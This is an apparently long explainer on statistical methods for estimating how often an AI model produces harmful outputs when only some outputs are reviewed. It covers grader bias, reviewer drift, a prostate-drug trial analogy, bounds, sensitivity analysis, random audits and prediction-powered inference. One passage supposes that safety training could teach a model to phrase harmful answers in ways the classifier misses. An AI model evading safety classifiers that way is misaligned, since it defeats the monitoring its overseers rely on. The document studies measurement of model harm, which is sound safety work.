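All seven language models tested over-flagged comments containing "you", to different degrees. When each model was set to flag as many comments as the human raters did, two Claude models exaggerated the trend by 0.39 and 0.49 points per level, and four of the other five exaggerated it by 0.18 to 0.26. The Claude models also agreed best with the human labels overall, so a developer who chose a grader by its overall agreement with people could end up with the one that distorted the comparison most.

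This bias may not affect safety reviews. In conversations between people and chatbots, Haiku did not flag safe messages containing "you" more often than other safe messages, although it flagged those with three or more such words more often than those with none. But safety training could change other features of an output that a grader wrongly associates with harm.

Accuracy measured on one group of outputs may also not hold for another. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested a model called Jev that estimates the probability that a statement is true, here that a prompt or an output is harmful. One of them manually checked some of the automated decisions:

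| Outputs checked | Actually harmful | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40 randomly chosen answers to harmful prompts, without Jev | 34 (85%) | 71% to 93% |
| All 13 outputs that Jev's output review blocked | 7 (54%) | 29% to 77% |

The table shows the risk of checking labels in one group and assuming that they are equally accurate elsewhere. It does not show that Jev became less accurate, because the samples are small and the two groups were selected by different rules. Jev reviewed the outputs without seeing the prompts, which may have made some outputs harder to judge.

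The study detected refusals by searching for 14 phrases, and the search counted a harmless answer about pineapples joining political parties as a refusal. If a new version of a model declined in different words, the search would count some of its refusals as answers, which could mislead a developer who measured safety this way.

### Keeping errors equal between versions

A developer can make it harder for reviewers to treat the versions differently by hiding each output's date and model name. Reviewers may still recognise a version from its style. To check, the developer can ask reviewers to guess which version produced each output. If they see equal numbers from both versions and guess right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

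Reviewers may become stricter or more lenient over time. Mixing both versions' outputs in one queue, in random order, means that any such change affects both versions at once. Mixing does not remove errors that the text itself causes, such as a grader's bias towards apologies.

After an ordinary release, all the old outputs have already been reviewed, but the developer can put them back in the queue. In the earlier example, the false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 0.3%. Reviewers applying their new standard would label about 245 of the old version's 49,000 unflagged outputs as harmful, instead of 147. The old version's estimate would rise to 1.089%. The new version's is 0.894%, so the estimated fall would be 0.195 percentage points, almost the true effect.

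If relabelling all the old reviews would take too long, a random sample is enough, as long as it includes outputs that reviewers originally labelled harmless. Rechecking only those labelled harmful would lower the old version's measured rate of harmful outputs even if standards had not changed, because reviewers would correct some false positives without finding any of the harm they had missed.

Relabelling with an automated grader is cheaper, but even a fixed grader is not perfectly consistent. When Yue and Vance had Haiku relabel a sample of comments in a later batch, 2.4% of its labels were different, although the overall trend barely changed.

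Relabelling also helps when the policy has changed. OpenAI warns that its definitions and measurement tools change over time, so future results may not be directly comparable with past ones. Applying the latest definitions to stored outputs from both versions of the model would make the results comparable again.

A fixed rubric, with written criteria and examples of borderline cases, removes one reason for labels to change. Reviewers' standards may still shift, however. Asking people to be consistent was not enough to prevent this in the blue-dot experiments, and Lyu and colleagues found that showing people examples did not reverse the effect of rarity. The developer also has to keep the context that reviewers see with each output constant. Yue and Vance examined a set of replies to news comments. Raters who saw only the replies had called 7.2% of them toxic, while other raters who also saw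 the comments being answered called 1.2% of them toxic.

The developer can measure reviewers' errors directly by seeding the queue with outputs whose correct labels it already knows. Airports use a similar method, Threat Image Projection, to insert a fictitious weapon into an X-ray image of a real bag, and tell the screener afterwards that it was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* how supervisors use the results to monitor screeners and send those who do poorly for more training.

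Seeded items can also change how people judge the other items. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with known targets and feedback, either scattered among the 250 ordinary trials or as part of a concentrated block, helped the students find more of the other targets without raising false alarms. When students searched for two letters, the benefit was greater for the letter that appeared more often in the seeded trials. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that in an earlier experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection but also increased false alarms.

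To measure reviewers' errors without changing them, a developer should therefore withhold immediate feedback and put the same share of harmful seeds among each version's outputs. The seeds should come from both versions, because reviewers' error rates on the old version's style may not apply to the new one's. Seeds that resemble only familiar harms would give a poor estimate of how often reviewers miss new kinds of harm.

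When harm is rare, a developer can correct for false positives with less work by rechecking the outputs that reviewers labelled harmful. In the example with rising false positives, reviewers label only 394 unflagged outputs as harmful, 147 from the old version and 247 from the new. A more careful panel could recheck all 394 without knowing which version produced them. If the panel judged them correctly, it would remove the 197 false positives and recover the true effect, and the developer would not need tens of thousands of seeded outputs. Finding missed harm would take much more work, because the panel would have to reread a sample of the 98,106 unflagged outputs labelled harmless.

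If an automated grader labels most of the outputs, careful human labels for a random sample can correct its errors. Yue and Vance developed one such method. It uses the same principle as the doubly robust correction for unreviewed outputs, with the grader's scores as the predictions. In their simulations, about a thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false trend. But human raters considered 7.6% of those comments toxic, and a developer studying rarer harms would probably need many more labels.

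## A drug trial in which treatment changed who was diagnosed

The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial tested finasteride, a drug for enlarged prostates. The drug affected both who was examined and how accurate the examination was, so the trial had both problems from the last two sections. Finasteride seemed to prevent a quarter of prostate cancers but to cause more of the aggressive ones. Researchers spent years working out whether it had caused those cancers or had only made them easier to find.

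### The trial

*The Influence of Finasteride on the Development of Prostate Cancer* (Thompson, Goodman and colleagues, 2003) reports a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 18,882 men aged 55 or over to take finasteride or a placebo for seven years. Every year, the men had a rectal examination and a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein whose level often rises with prostate cancer. The researchers recommended a biopsy if the examination was abnormal or the PSA level was above 4.0. In a biopsy, a doctor takes small samples of the prostate with a needle. Pathologists gave each tumour a Gleason score, and a score of 7 to 10 counted as high-grade.

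| | Placebo | Finasteride |
|---|---|---|
| Men in the final analysis | 4,692 | 4,368 |
| Prostate cancer | 1,147 (24.4%) | 803 (18.4%) |
| High-grade cancer | 237 (5.1%) | 280 (6.4%) |

Most of the extra high-grade cancers had the highest scores. SWOG, the research network that ran the trial, counted 90 tumours with scores of 8 to 10 in the finasteride group and 53 in the placebo group. The two groups had almost equal numbers of tumours with a score of 7.

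Finasteride roughly halves PSA levels, so without an adjustment far fewer men taking it would have crossed the threshold for a biopsy. According to The Cancer Letter's *20-year follow-up data are in* (2019), the trial's designers adjusted the PSA results but knew they could not do so precisely. They also had no way to adjust for the drug's effect on the rectal examination. They therefore planned to biopsy every man at the end of the seven years, whatever his test results.

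Many men never had that biopsy. *A tale of two trials*, a review of this trial and a similar one, reports that 25.4% of the finasteride group and 22.8% of the placebo group declined it. With deaths and other losses included, the final analysis left out 46.3% of the finasteride group and 42.4% of the placebo group.

The drug also made the examinations more accurate. It shrinks the prostate, so a biopsy needle is more likely to hit a tumour, and later analyses found that PSA tests and rectal examinations detected cancer better in men taking it. Better detection raised the share of existing cancers found by biopsy in the finasteride group, which biased the comparison in the opposite direction from the placebo group's extra biopsies.

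The timing of the extra high-grade cancers suggests better detection. They appeared in the first year, and the relative risk did not grow with longer treatment. Patient Care also reports that the excess showed up in biopsies prompted by a test result but not in those at the end of the study. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the final biopsies included only men whom doctors had not already diagnosed.

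### Correcting for missing biopsies and wrong grades

In 2008, Redman, Tangen and colleagues tried to correct for these biases one at a time in *Finasteride Does Not Increase the Risk of High-grade Prostate Cancer*. They used slightly later data than the original report, covering 15,990 men who had reached the seven-year mark. Of these, 10,182 had a known outcome, either a cancer diagnosis during the trial or a biopsy at the end.

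The first step dealt with the other 5,800 or so men. Redman and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to predict each man's chance of having a known outcome from his treatment, age, race, initial PSA level, family history, whether a test had prompted a biopsy, and whether he had already had a negative biopsy. They then used these chances for inverse probability weighting.

This assumes selection exchangeability among men who match on all these facts. The assumption would fail if, for example, men with symptoms the trial did not record were more likely both to accept a biopsy and to have cancer.

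The second step corrected the grades. Some men with cancer had their prostate removed, which allowed pathologists to examine the whole organ instead of a few samples. Redman and colleagues had these results for 500 of the 2,017 men with cancer. They weighted the 500 to represent all the men with cancer, estimated what share of the cancers were truly high-grade, and multiplied that share by the cancer rate from the first step.

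| High-grade cancer | Placebo | Finasteride | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with a known outcome | 4.8% | 5.8% | 1.21 (1.02 to 1.42) |
| After correcting for missing outcomes | 4.2% | 4.8% | 1.14 (0.96 to 1.35) |
| After also correcting the grades | 8.2% | 6.0% | 0.73 (0.56 to 0.96) |

The first correction removed only about a third of the apparent increase. In effect, it assigned high-grade cancer to 3.0% of the men without a known outcome in the placebo group and 3.1% of those in the finasteride group, so nearly all of the remaining excess was among men with known outcomes.

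The second correction reversed the result. Biopsies had classed 20% of the placebo group's cancers and 33% of the finasteride group's as high-grade. After the correction, the shares were 39% and 41%. Biopsies had apparently missed the aggressive part of many tumours in the placebo group's larger prostates. Because the corrected shares were almost equal and the finasteride group had fewer cancers overall, it also had fewer high-grade cancers.

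This reversal depends on 500 men who were not a random sample. They were younger than the other men with cancer, had higher initial PSA levels, and were more likely to have had a test that prompted their biopsy. Redman and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes every man with cancer could have had the operation. This is the positivity assumption again, and it is doubtful for men too old or ill for surgery.

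Biopsies can also miss a cancer altogether. Redman and colleagues calculated that if biopsies found 80% of high-grade cancers in the finasteride group and 70% in the placebo group, both groups would have a rate of 6% before correcting the grades. A modest difference in detection could therefore explain the whole excess, even without the 500 operations.

### Men who would have had cancer either way

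Shepherd, Redman and Ankerst (2008), in *Does finasteride affect the severity of prostate cancer?*, asked the narrower question of whether finasteride made the cancer more severe in men who would have developed it on either treatment. Comparing all the diagnosed men cannot answer this. If the drug mainly prevented mild cancers, a larger share of the remaining ones would be severe even if no tumour had become worse.

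Nobody can tell which men belong to this group, so the answer depends on assumptions. The simplest is that every man with cancer on finasteride would also have had it on the placebo. The trial's 2003 counts then give the following limits for every 100 men in each group:

- On finasteride, 18.4 men have cancer, 6.4 of them high-grade. All 18.4 belong to the group of interest, so 35% of that group has high-grade cancer.
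- On the placebo, 24.4 men have cancer, 5.1 of them high-grade. Finasteride would have prevented 6.1 of the 24.4 cancers, but we don't know which.
- If all the prevented cancers were low-grade, 27% of the group would have high-grade cancer on the placebo. If they included all the high-grade ones, the share would be zero.

The drug would therefore increase the share of high-grade cancers by 7 to 35 percentage points, although these counts include no correction for detection or grading.

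Shepherd and colleagues also allowed for cancers that would have appeared only on finasteride. Their code, which VUMC hosts, marks the ranges that two experts, labelled "Thompson" and "Dr Kristal", considered plausible. Thompson's ranges imply that almost every man with cancer on finasteride would also have had it on the placebo, and that this was slightly more likely if the cancer was high-grade. Kristal's imply that up to a fifth of these men would not have had it on the placebo, and that high-grade cancers were more common in this group. Applied to the 2003 counts, Thompson's ranges give an increase of about 13 to 14 points, while Kristal's give an increase of between zero and about 10 points.

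A man who gets cancer only on finasteride is outside the group of interest, so his cancer does not count towards the effect. This is how Kristal's ranges can give the smaller effect even though they are more compatible with the drug causing high-grade cancer. An effect of zero in this group would not show that the drug was safe for everyone.

Shepherd and colleagues then adjusted for missing biopsies and used the grades from removed prostates. The grades matter. If we apply the simplest assumption to Redman and colleagues' fully corrected rates, the limits run from a fall of 15 points to an increase of 29, so we can no longer tell from the data even the direction of the effect in this group.

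### How these methods differ from adapted g-computation

Redman and colleagues' first step comes closest to adapted g-computation. It has the same aim and the same assumption about missing outcomes. It also calculates the average separately for each treatment group, which avoids the error in standard g-computation. The main difference is that it models the chance that an outcome is known instead of the outcome itself.

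The second step has no counterpart in adapted g-computation, which treats every recorded outcome as true.

The trial also had a complication that Zivich and Lu's examples leave out. A cancer found early in the trial counted as a known outcome, but a man whose early biopsy was negative still needed another at the end. Whether a man had cancer therefore affected whether his outcome became known. Redman and colleagues' correction works only if the recorded prompts and earlier biopsies account for this.

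Shepherd and colleagues' method differs more fundamentally. It estimates the effect in a subgroup whose members nobody can identify, whereas adapted g-computation estimates the effect for everyone.

Another reanalysis, *Detection bias due to the effect of finasteride on prostate volume* (2007), did model the outcome. It fitted a model of high-grade cancer to men on the placebo and applied it to men on finasteride, adjusting for prostate size. The model predicted 239 high-grade cancers, and Oncology NEWS International's *Tumor shrinkage explains excess high-grade cancers in PCPT* reports that the actual number was 243. But finasteride itself changes prostate size. A man with a small prostate on the drug might have had a large one on the placebo, so he may not be comparable with a man whose prostate is small without the drug. Adapted g-computation avoids this comparison by using each group's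 own outcomes. The 2007 paper warns about relying on measurements taken after randomisation, and NEJM Journal Watch pointed out that most of its authors worked for a manufacturer of finasteride.

### Deaths over the following years

If finasteride had caused many aggressive cancers, more of the men who took it should eventually have died. Thompson, Goodman and colleagues (2013), in *Long-Term Survival of Participants in the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial*, found 2,538 deaths in the finasteride group and 2,496 in the placebo group after up to 18 years. The hazard ratio, which compares the death rates, was 1.02 (95% interval 0.97 to 1.08). However, most of the death records did not give a cause, and prostate cancer causes such a small share of deaths at these ages that a difference in prostate cancer deaths could easily be too small to detect in the total.

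A later analysis used records that included causes of death. SWOG's *The Final Verdict on Finasteride* (2019) reports 42 deaths from prostate cancer in the finasteride group and 56 in the placebo group, after a median follow-up of 18.4 years. Healio's *Finasteride shows long-term safety for prostate cancer prevention* (2019) gives the hazard ratio as 0.75, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 1.12.

These results make a large increase in deadly cancers unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against a small one. By 2004, doctors had diagnosed 333 high-grade cancers in the finasteride group and 286 in the placebo group, a difference of 47. Targeted Oncology reports that 20 of the placebo group's prostate cancer deaths involved high-grade tumours. If the 47 extra cancers were real and as deadly as the placebo group's, they would have caused about three deaths. Chance alone could shift the difference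 in prostate cancer deaths between the two groups by about ten.

Death also depends partly on detection. If finasteride helped doctors find aggressive tumours earlier, earlier treatment might have saved some of the men, which could hide a real increase in such tumours.

The US Food and Drug Administration took a more cautious view than the trial's researchers. In 2011, it required the labels of finasteride and similar drugs to warn of a possible increase in high-grade prostate cancer, and it noted that it had not approved any of these drugs as a way to prevent the disease. SWOG noted in 2019 that the warning was still on the labels.

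Even if better detection is the likelier explanation, there are reasons for caution. A preventive drug is given to healthy men, and this one mainly reduced low-grade cancers, many of which would never have caused harm. *5-α reductase inhibitors and prostate cancer prevention* reports that the reduction in cancer was only 9% when counting only biopsies prompted by a test result. Stapff and Palm (2019) replied to the 2019 results in *More on Long-Term Effects of Finasteride on Prostate Cancer Mortality* and raised the drug's effect on PSA as a remaining concern. Outside a trial, a doctor who forgets to adjust PSA results for this effect could miss a cancer.

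### The same structure in a review queue

| In the trial | For model outputs |
|---|---|
| Placebo or finasteride | Version before or after safety training (A) |
| PSA level and rectal examination | Signal (X) |
| Having a known outcome, usually from a biopsy | Review (S) |
| High-grade tumour | Harm (Y) |
| Size of the prostate | Anything about an output that makes harm easier or harder for a reviewer to spot |
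| Examination of the whole prostate | A more careful second review |

Correcting only for which outputs reach review would be like stopping after Redman and colleagues' first step. If the new version's harmful answers are easier to recognize than the old version's, reviewers will catch a larger share of them, and the training could appear to increase harm even after the correction.

Developers rarely have an equivalent of the death records. A harmful answer may lead to an injury or a crime, but the developer usually doesn't find out. When it does, it is often because someone has already connected the event to the model.

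## Bounds, sensitivity analysis and random audits

A developer that doubts its assumptions about which outputs get reviewed can drop them and report a range of possible effects, or keep them and work out how wrong they would have to be to change the conclusion. If it can still collect labels, it can review a random sample of outputs, which makes the most doubtful assumption true.

### Bounds

Suppose that reviewers in the worked example with two million prompts read a random half of the flagged outputs and no unflagged ones. Harmful flagged outputs make up 0.6% of the old version's traffic and 0.4% of the new version's. If the developer knows only that somewhere between 0% and 1% of unflagged outputs are harmful, the harmful-output rates are:

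- Old: 0.6% + 0.98 × (0% to 1%) = 0.60% to 1.58%
- New: 0.4% + 0.99 × (0% to 1%) = 0.40% to 1.39%

In the best case for the training, the new version has its lowest possible rate and the old version its highest, a change of −1.18 percentage points. In the worst case, the change is +0.79 points, so the developer can't tell whether the training helped.

The economist Charles Manski set out the general form in 1989. If the harm rate among version a's unreviewed outputs lies between L and H, then E[Yᵃ] lies between these two values:

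E[Y | A = a, S = 1] × Pr(S = 1 | A = a) + L × Pr(S = 0 | A = a)

E[Y | A = a, S = 1] × Pr(S = 1 | A = a) + H × Pr(S = 0 | A = a)

With no assumptions, L is 0 and H is 1. The width of the range then equals the share of missing outcomes, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains. Reviewers in the example leave 99% of the old version's outputs unread, so its rate could be anything from 0.3% to 99.3%. More traffic would not narrow this range. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) stresses that this kind of missing information is a separate problem from a small sample. In 1953, the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys with missing answers, but he gave them up because they were often so wide, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023).

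Narrower bounds need stronger assumptions. In the example, the range excludes zero only if the developer can justify assuming that the unflagged harm rate is at most about 0.2%, which happens to be the true rate. The developer could instead assume that the new version's unflagged rate is at most 0.1 percentage points above the old version's, which would mean that harm fell by at least 0.09 percentage points. But that assumption fails if the training taught the model to phrase harmful answers in ways the classifier misses.

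In 2009, the economist David Lee published bounds on treatment effects in randomised studies. They cover only the units whose outcomes researchers would observe under either treatment. For a developer, these are the prompts whose outputs would reach review whichever version of the model answered. Lee assumed monotonicity, which *Lee Bounds for Random Objects* (2026) defines as the treatment moving selection in only one direction. For instance, training might remove outputs from the review queue but never add any.

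The earlier example of the blunt and gentle versions, in which training halves the harm, illustrates the method. Each version answered 10,000 prompts. Reviewers found 100 harmful outputs among the 1,400 they read from the old version, and 50 among the 680 they read from the new one. Under monotonicity, any prompt whose new output was reviewed would also have had its old output reviewed. So about 680 of the old version's 1,400 reviewed outputs answer prompts of this kind, but nobody knows which. If they include all 100 harmful outputs, the old rate for these prompts is 14.7%, and if they include none, it is zero. The new rate is 7.4%, so the effect lies between −7.4 and +7.4 percentage points.

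Even an exact answer would apply to only 6.8% of prompts, and Lee's bounds give no information about outputs that would go unreviewed under either version. The effect across all traffic in that example is −1.0 points.

Monotonicity is also doubtful here. A new version that refuses more gently may draw fewer user reports but trigger a classifier more often, because its caveats name the danger. Random assignment doesn't make monotonicity more plausible, and *Partial Identification under Stratified Randomization* (2026) treats it as a separate assumption even in a carefully randomised design. Valid bounds can also be uninformative. In a simulation with 100,000 observations in *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025), Lee's bounds consistently contained the true effect but always included zero as well. A tighter set of bounds never contained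 the true effect, because it relied on an incorrect model of selection.

### Sensitivity analysis

Bounds treat every possibility within the range alike. A sensitivity analysis starts from the usual estimate and moves away from it by degrees. One way is to let the odds of harm differ between unreviewed and reviewed outputs with the same signal:

odds among unreviewed outputs = Γₐ × odds among reviewed outputs

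Selection exchangeability means that Γₐ is 1. The factor can differ between versions, so the old one has Γ₀ and the new one Γ₁. If p is the harm rate among reviewed outputs with a given signal, the rate among unreviewed ones is:

p* = Γₐp / (1 − p + Γₐp)

The developer then averages p and p*, weighting p by the number of outputs reviewers read and p* by the number they did not read, and combines the signal groups as before.

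In the original worked example, reviewers read half of the flagged outputs and 5% of the unflagged ones. Suppose Γ₁ is 2. The new version's unread flagged outputs are then harmful 57.1% of the time instead of 40%, and its unread unflagged outputs 0.399% of the time instead of 0.2%. Its harmful-output rate becomes:

0.01 × (0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 57.1%) + 0.99 × (0.05 × 0.2% + 0.95 × 0.399%) = 0.871%

That is higher than the old version's 0.796%. The table gives the estimated effect, in percentage points, for other combinations:

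| | Γ₁ = 0.5 | Γ₁ = 1 | Γ₁ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Γ₀ = 0.5 | −0.150 | +0.019 | +0.292 |
| Γ₀ = 1 | −0.367 | −0.198 | +0.075 |
| Γ₀ = 2 | −0.714 | −0.545 | −0.272 |

If the old version's reviews are representative, the training appears to help until Γ₁ reaches about 1.7, though the 95% interval includes zero from about 1.4. If both versions have the same factor, that factor would have to be in the hundreds to reverse the sign of the estimated effect. The conclusion therefore depends on whether review missed harm to a different degree in the two versions.

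A factor of 1.7 is plausible. In an earlier example, reviewers read the worst-looking flagged outputs first, and the odds of harm in the flagged outputs they skipped were a quarter of the odds in those they read, a factor of four.

Chung and Lin (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias*, present a grid like this as a plot. They used a Taiwanese health survey of 15,247 people, 88% of whom agreed to let researchers link their answers to insurance records. Among those who agreed, smokers had 0.76 times the odds of nonsmokers of having had a proctoscopy, a type of bowel examination. Chung and Lin varied how strongly smoking and the examination each affected consent. They considered a reversal of the association implausible, because both would have had to make people much less likely to agree. They also had the answers of people who refused, and the odds ratio in the full survey was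 0.69.

Their model assumes that having been examined changed the odds of consent by the same factor for smokers and nonsmokers. In the developer's case, this would force Γ₀ and Γ₁ to be equal, leaving only the diagonal of the table, where all three estimates are negative. A developer who used the method unchanged would conclude that the result was robust.

### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison in which the true effect is zero, so any apparent effect must come from bias. In one study of flu vaccines, vaccinated older people were hospitalised less often than unvaccinated ones, but the gap was nearly the same before the flu season as during it. The vaccine can't prevent flu that isn't circulating, so at least part of the gap came from healthier people choosing to get vaccinated.

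Li, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness*, use negative controls to correct an estimate as well as to detect bias. The studies they consider include only people who got tested for an infection. The method needs two controls that share hidden causes with vaccination and infection. One is an exposure that affects neither infection nor testing, such as an unrelated earlier vaccination, and the other is an outcome that the vaccine doesn't affect, such as an injury. The association between the two controls carries information about the hidden causes, which lets the analyst adjust for them without measuring them.

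Li and colleagues applied this to COVID-19 vaccines, using health records from the University of Michigan. A standard regression estimated the vaccines' effectiveness at 95.8%. Correcting with negative controls lowered the estimate to 94.0%, a small but statistically significant change. Randomised trials had reported 94% and 95% for the two main vaccines, though the Michigan data also included a third vaccine.

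The case closest to a review queue is when the vaccine affects who gets tested. Li and colleagues call this treatment-induced selection and note that it can occur even in a randomised trial. Their method can still estimate an odds ratio in this case, but it needs further assumptions. The vaccine must change the odds of infection by the same factor regardless of people's hidden characteristics. The control outcome must not affect whether people get tested, which is doubtful if that outcome is an injury that brings someone to a hospital. Infection must also multiply the chance of being tested by the same factor in vaccinated and unvaccinated people with the same characteristics.

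Safety training can easily break the last assumption. In the worked example, if reviewers read only flagged outputs, a harmful output from the old version is 53 times as likely to reach review as a harmless one. For the new version, it is 111 times as likely, because the training removed many flags on harmless outputs. The true odds ratio for harm is 0.75, but among reviewed outputs it is 1.56. Negative controls would not remove this error unless hidden causes explained the difference.

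Detection is a more realistic use for a developer. Reviewers could record something fixed before the model answered, such as whether the prompt states a violent purpose. Random assignment gives both versions the same share of such prompts, apart from chance. If the developer runs the adapted method with this label in place of harm and finds a clear difference between versions, something is wrong with the reviews or the analysis. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that they are sound, because reviewers may choose what to review based on the answers and not the prompts.

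### Doubly robust estimators

A short formula shows why the doubly robust estimator from research on verification bias needs only the predictions of harm or the chances of review to be right. Let ρ and π be the true chances of harm and of review for outputs of one version with a given signal, and ρ̂ and π̂ the analyst's estimates. In large samples, the bias is the average of:

(ρ̂ − ρ) × (1 − π/π̂)

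If either estimate is exact, one bracket is zero and so is the bias. If both are slightly wrong, the bias is the product of two small errors. For example, if the predicted harm rate is 20% too high and the assumed chance of review is 10% too high, the final estimate is only 1.8% too high.

This protection does not hold if reviewers also choose outputs for reasons that were not recorded. Both models use only the version and the signal, so neither would accurately describe the outputs that reviewers skip. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists the conditions for recent versions of the method, including selection exchangeability, positivity and one correct model.

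Dividing by an estimated chance of observation gives unstable weights when that chance is close to zero, so Bjelac, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models*, train a random forest to learn the weights directly. In simulations with 16,000 observations and a true effect of 1, the estimate was 0.70 from a method that ignored selection, 1.06 from an existing doubly robust method and 1.03 from the new one. With 1,000 observations, the existing method was slightly closer to the true effect than the new one. A developer that logs its review probabilities doesn't need to estimate the weights.

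Their second addition is more useful here, because it is a sensitivity analysis for hidden causes of selection:

|bias| ≤ scale × C_Y × C_S

The analyst can calculate the scale from the data. C_Y measures how much of the remaining variation in the outcome the hidden cause explains, and C_S measures how much the hidden cause changes the weights. Bjelac and colleagues applied this method to the gender wage gap in the United States, where some workers don't report their wages. Among college graduates, correcting for the missing wages raised the estimated gap from about 0.10 to 0.13 on a logarithmic scale. A hidden cause would have to explain at least 6.3% of the remaining variation in both wages and reporting to erase the gap, and they report that no recorded variable explains that much.

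A developer can't simply enter the signal as one of the variables in this method. The method averages predictions over everyone in the study, as standard g-computation does, and assumes that the hidden cause is unrelated to treatment among people with the same recorded variables. But intent and version are related among outputs with the same signal. The developer would instead have to estimate each version's rate from that version's outputs alone and apply the bound to each rate.

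### Random audits

In a random audit, a computer draws outputs for review with probabilities that the developer sets and records. Two outputs with the same version and signal have the same chance of selection whatever they contain. Selection exchangeability therefore holds by design, and the developer doesn't have to argue about what reviewers noticed or why they opened a case. Positivity holds as long as every probability is above zero.

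Reviewers still have to label every output the computer draws. If they skip 1% of the old version's unflagged draws, then in the worst case every skipped output is harmful, which would add 0.98 percentage points to the old version's estimated rate, five times the effect of the training. A sensitivity analysis would probably give a smaller error, but labelling the whole sample is better. An audit also doesn't correct for mislabelled outputs or a change in the mix of prompts between two periods.

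The developer still has to decide how many outputs to draw from each signal group. The variance of the estimate is smallest when the number of reviews in a group is proportional to:

Wₓ × √(pₓ(1 − pₓ))

Wₓ is the group's share of outputs and the square root is the standard deviation of harm within it. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, and *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) adapts it to testing language models. For the old version in the worked example:

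- Flagged: 0.02 × √(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.0092
- Unflagged: 0.98 × √(0.002 × 0.998) = 0.0438

The unflagged group should therefore get 0.0438/0.0530, or about 83%, of the reviews. With 59,000 reviews, the earlier variance formula, including its second sum for chance differences between prompts, gives these standard errors for the old version's rate:

| Allocation | Flagged reviews | Unflagged reviews | Standard error, in points |
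|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 1,180 | about 57,820 | 0.037 |
| In proportion to group size | 1,180 | 57,820 | 0.033 |
| Half to each group | 29,500 | 29,500 | 0.026 |
| Neyman | 10,212 | 48,788 | 0.022 |

The original example's split of 10,000 and 49,000 was almost optimal. A simple random sample would need about 160,000 reviews to be as precise.

The rule requires harm rates that the developer doesn't know yet, so it has to guess them or run a small pilot. A poor guess makes the estimate only slightly less precise. If the developer thought that only 0.05% of unflagged outputs were harmful, a quarter of the true rate, it would send 71% of the reviews to that group, and the standard error would rise from 0.022 to 0.023.

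The best simple rule for dividing reviews among groups depends on how common failures are. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) grouped GPT-5.5's answers to a knowledge test by the model's stated confidence and audited 200 of them. The model's overall accuracy was 80.5%. Giving each group the same number of reviews produced a typical error of 4.6 points, compared with 2.5 for allocation by size and 2.4 for Neyman allocation. Equal numbers did badly because some groups were tiny and wrong answers were fairly common in every group. In the worked example, by contrast, 75% of the old version's harm is in 2% of its traffic, so oversampling that 2% makes the estimate more accurate.

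Pinterest has run a similar audit every day for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, sample posts with a probability that rises with views and with a classifier's risk score. A small constant keeps every post's probability above zero. They use inverse probability weighting, so the score affects only the estimate's precision. When they made the score less accurate in a simulation, the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate, while the confidence interval widened by up to 63%.

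In production, using the score raised the share of violating posts in the sample by 6 to 11 times. In the simulation, relying more heavily on the score by raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because a few violating posts with low scores then had very large weights.

Pinterest also has a cheaper method for experiments, described in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026). It uses the daily audit to estimate how often posts in each score range belong to a category, then applies those rates to every group in every experiment. In about 300 checks, the method's 95% interval contained the estimate from direct labelling 92% of the time. But it did worse in an experiment that filtered out posts with high scores. It estimated that the filter had cut one category by 27.0%, compared with 19.4% from direct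 labelling, and a second category by 36.0%, compared with 23.5%. Chance could explain either gap, but the method gave the larger reduction both times.

The method assumes that a score means the same thing in every group, which is risky when the treatment changes the scores. In the worked example, a third of all reviewed flagged outputs are harmful. Applying that rate to both versions gives an estimated fall of 0.331 points, but the true fall is 0.198. A developer should use a separate rate for each version.

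### Combining human labels with automated grades

A grader model can label all the traffic, while people label a random sample. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, uses the human labels to correct the grader's errors. The original version takes the grader's average over the outputs without human labels and subtracts the grader's average error on the outputs with them. A later version, PPI++, adds a number λ that controls how much the grader counts:

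estimate = human average + λ × (grader's average on outputs without human labels − grader's average on outputs with them)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the grader is biased, and that a good choice of λ makes the estimate at least as precise as one from the human labels alone.

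The choice of λ matters when harm is rare. Suppose people label a random 50,000 of the new version's million outputs, and a grader labels all million. The grader catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly labels 0.5% of harmless ones as harmful, so almost half of the outputs it labels harmful are harmless. The human labels alone would give a standard error of 0.034 percentage points. With λ at 1, the grader's false positives add enough noise to raise the standard error slightly, to 0.035. The best λ is about 0.5, which lowers it to 0.026. Matching that without the grader would take about 90,000 human labels.

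Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, relate this approach to older methods. They prove that, under their assumptions, no method for yes-or-no labels is more precise in large samples than PPI++ with the best λ. The original method is also more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction, which uses the grader's sensitivity and specificity. Their explanation resembles g-computation, with the grade in place of the signal. The analyst uses the human sample to estimate how often outputs with a given grade are really harmful, then averages those rates over all the traffic. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) also traces the approach to earlier work on missing data and surveys.

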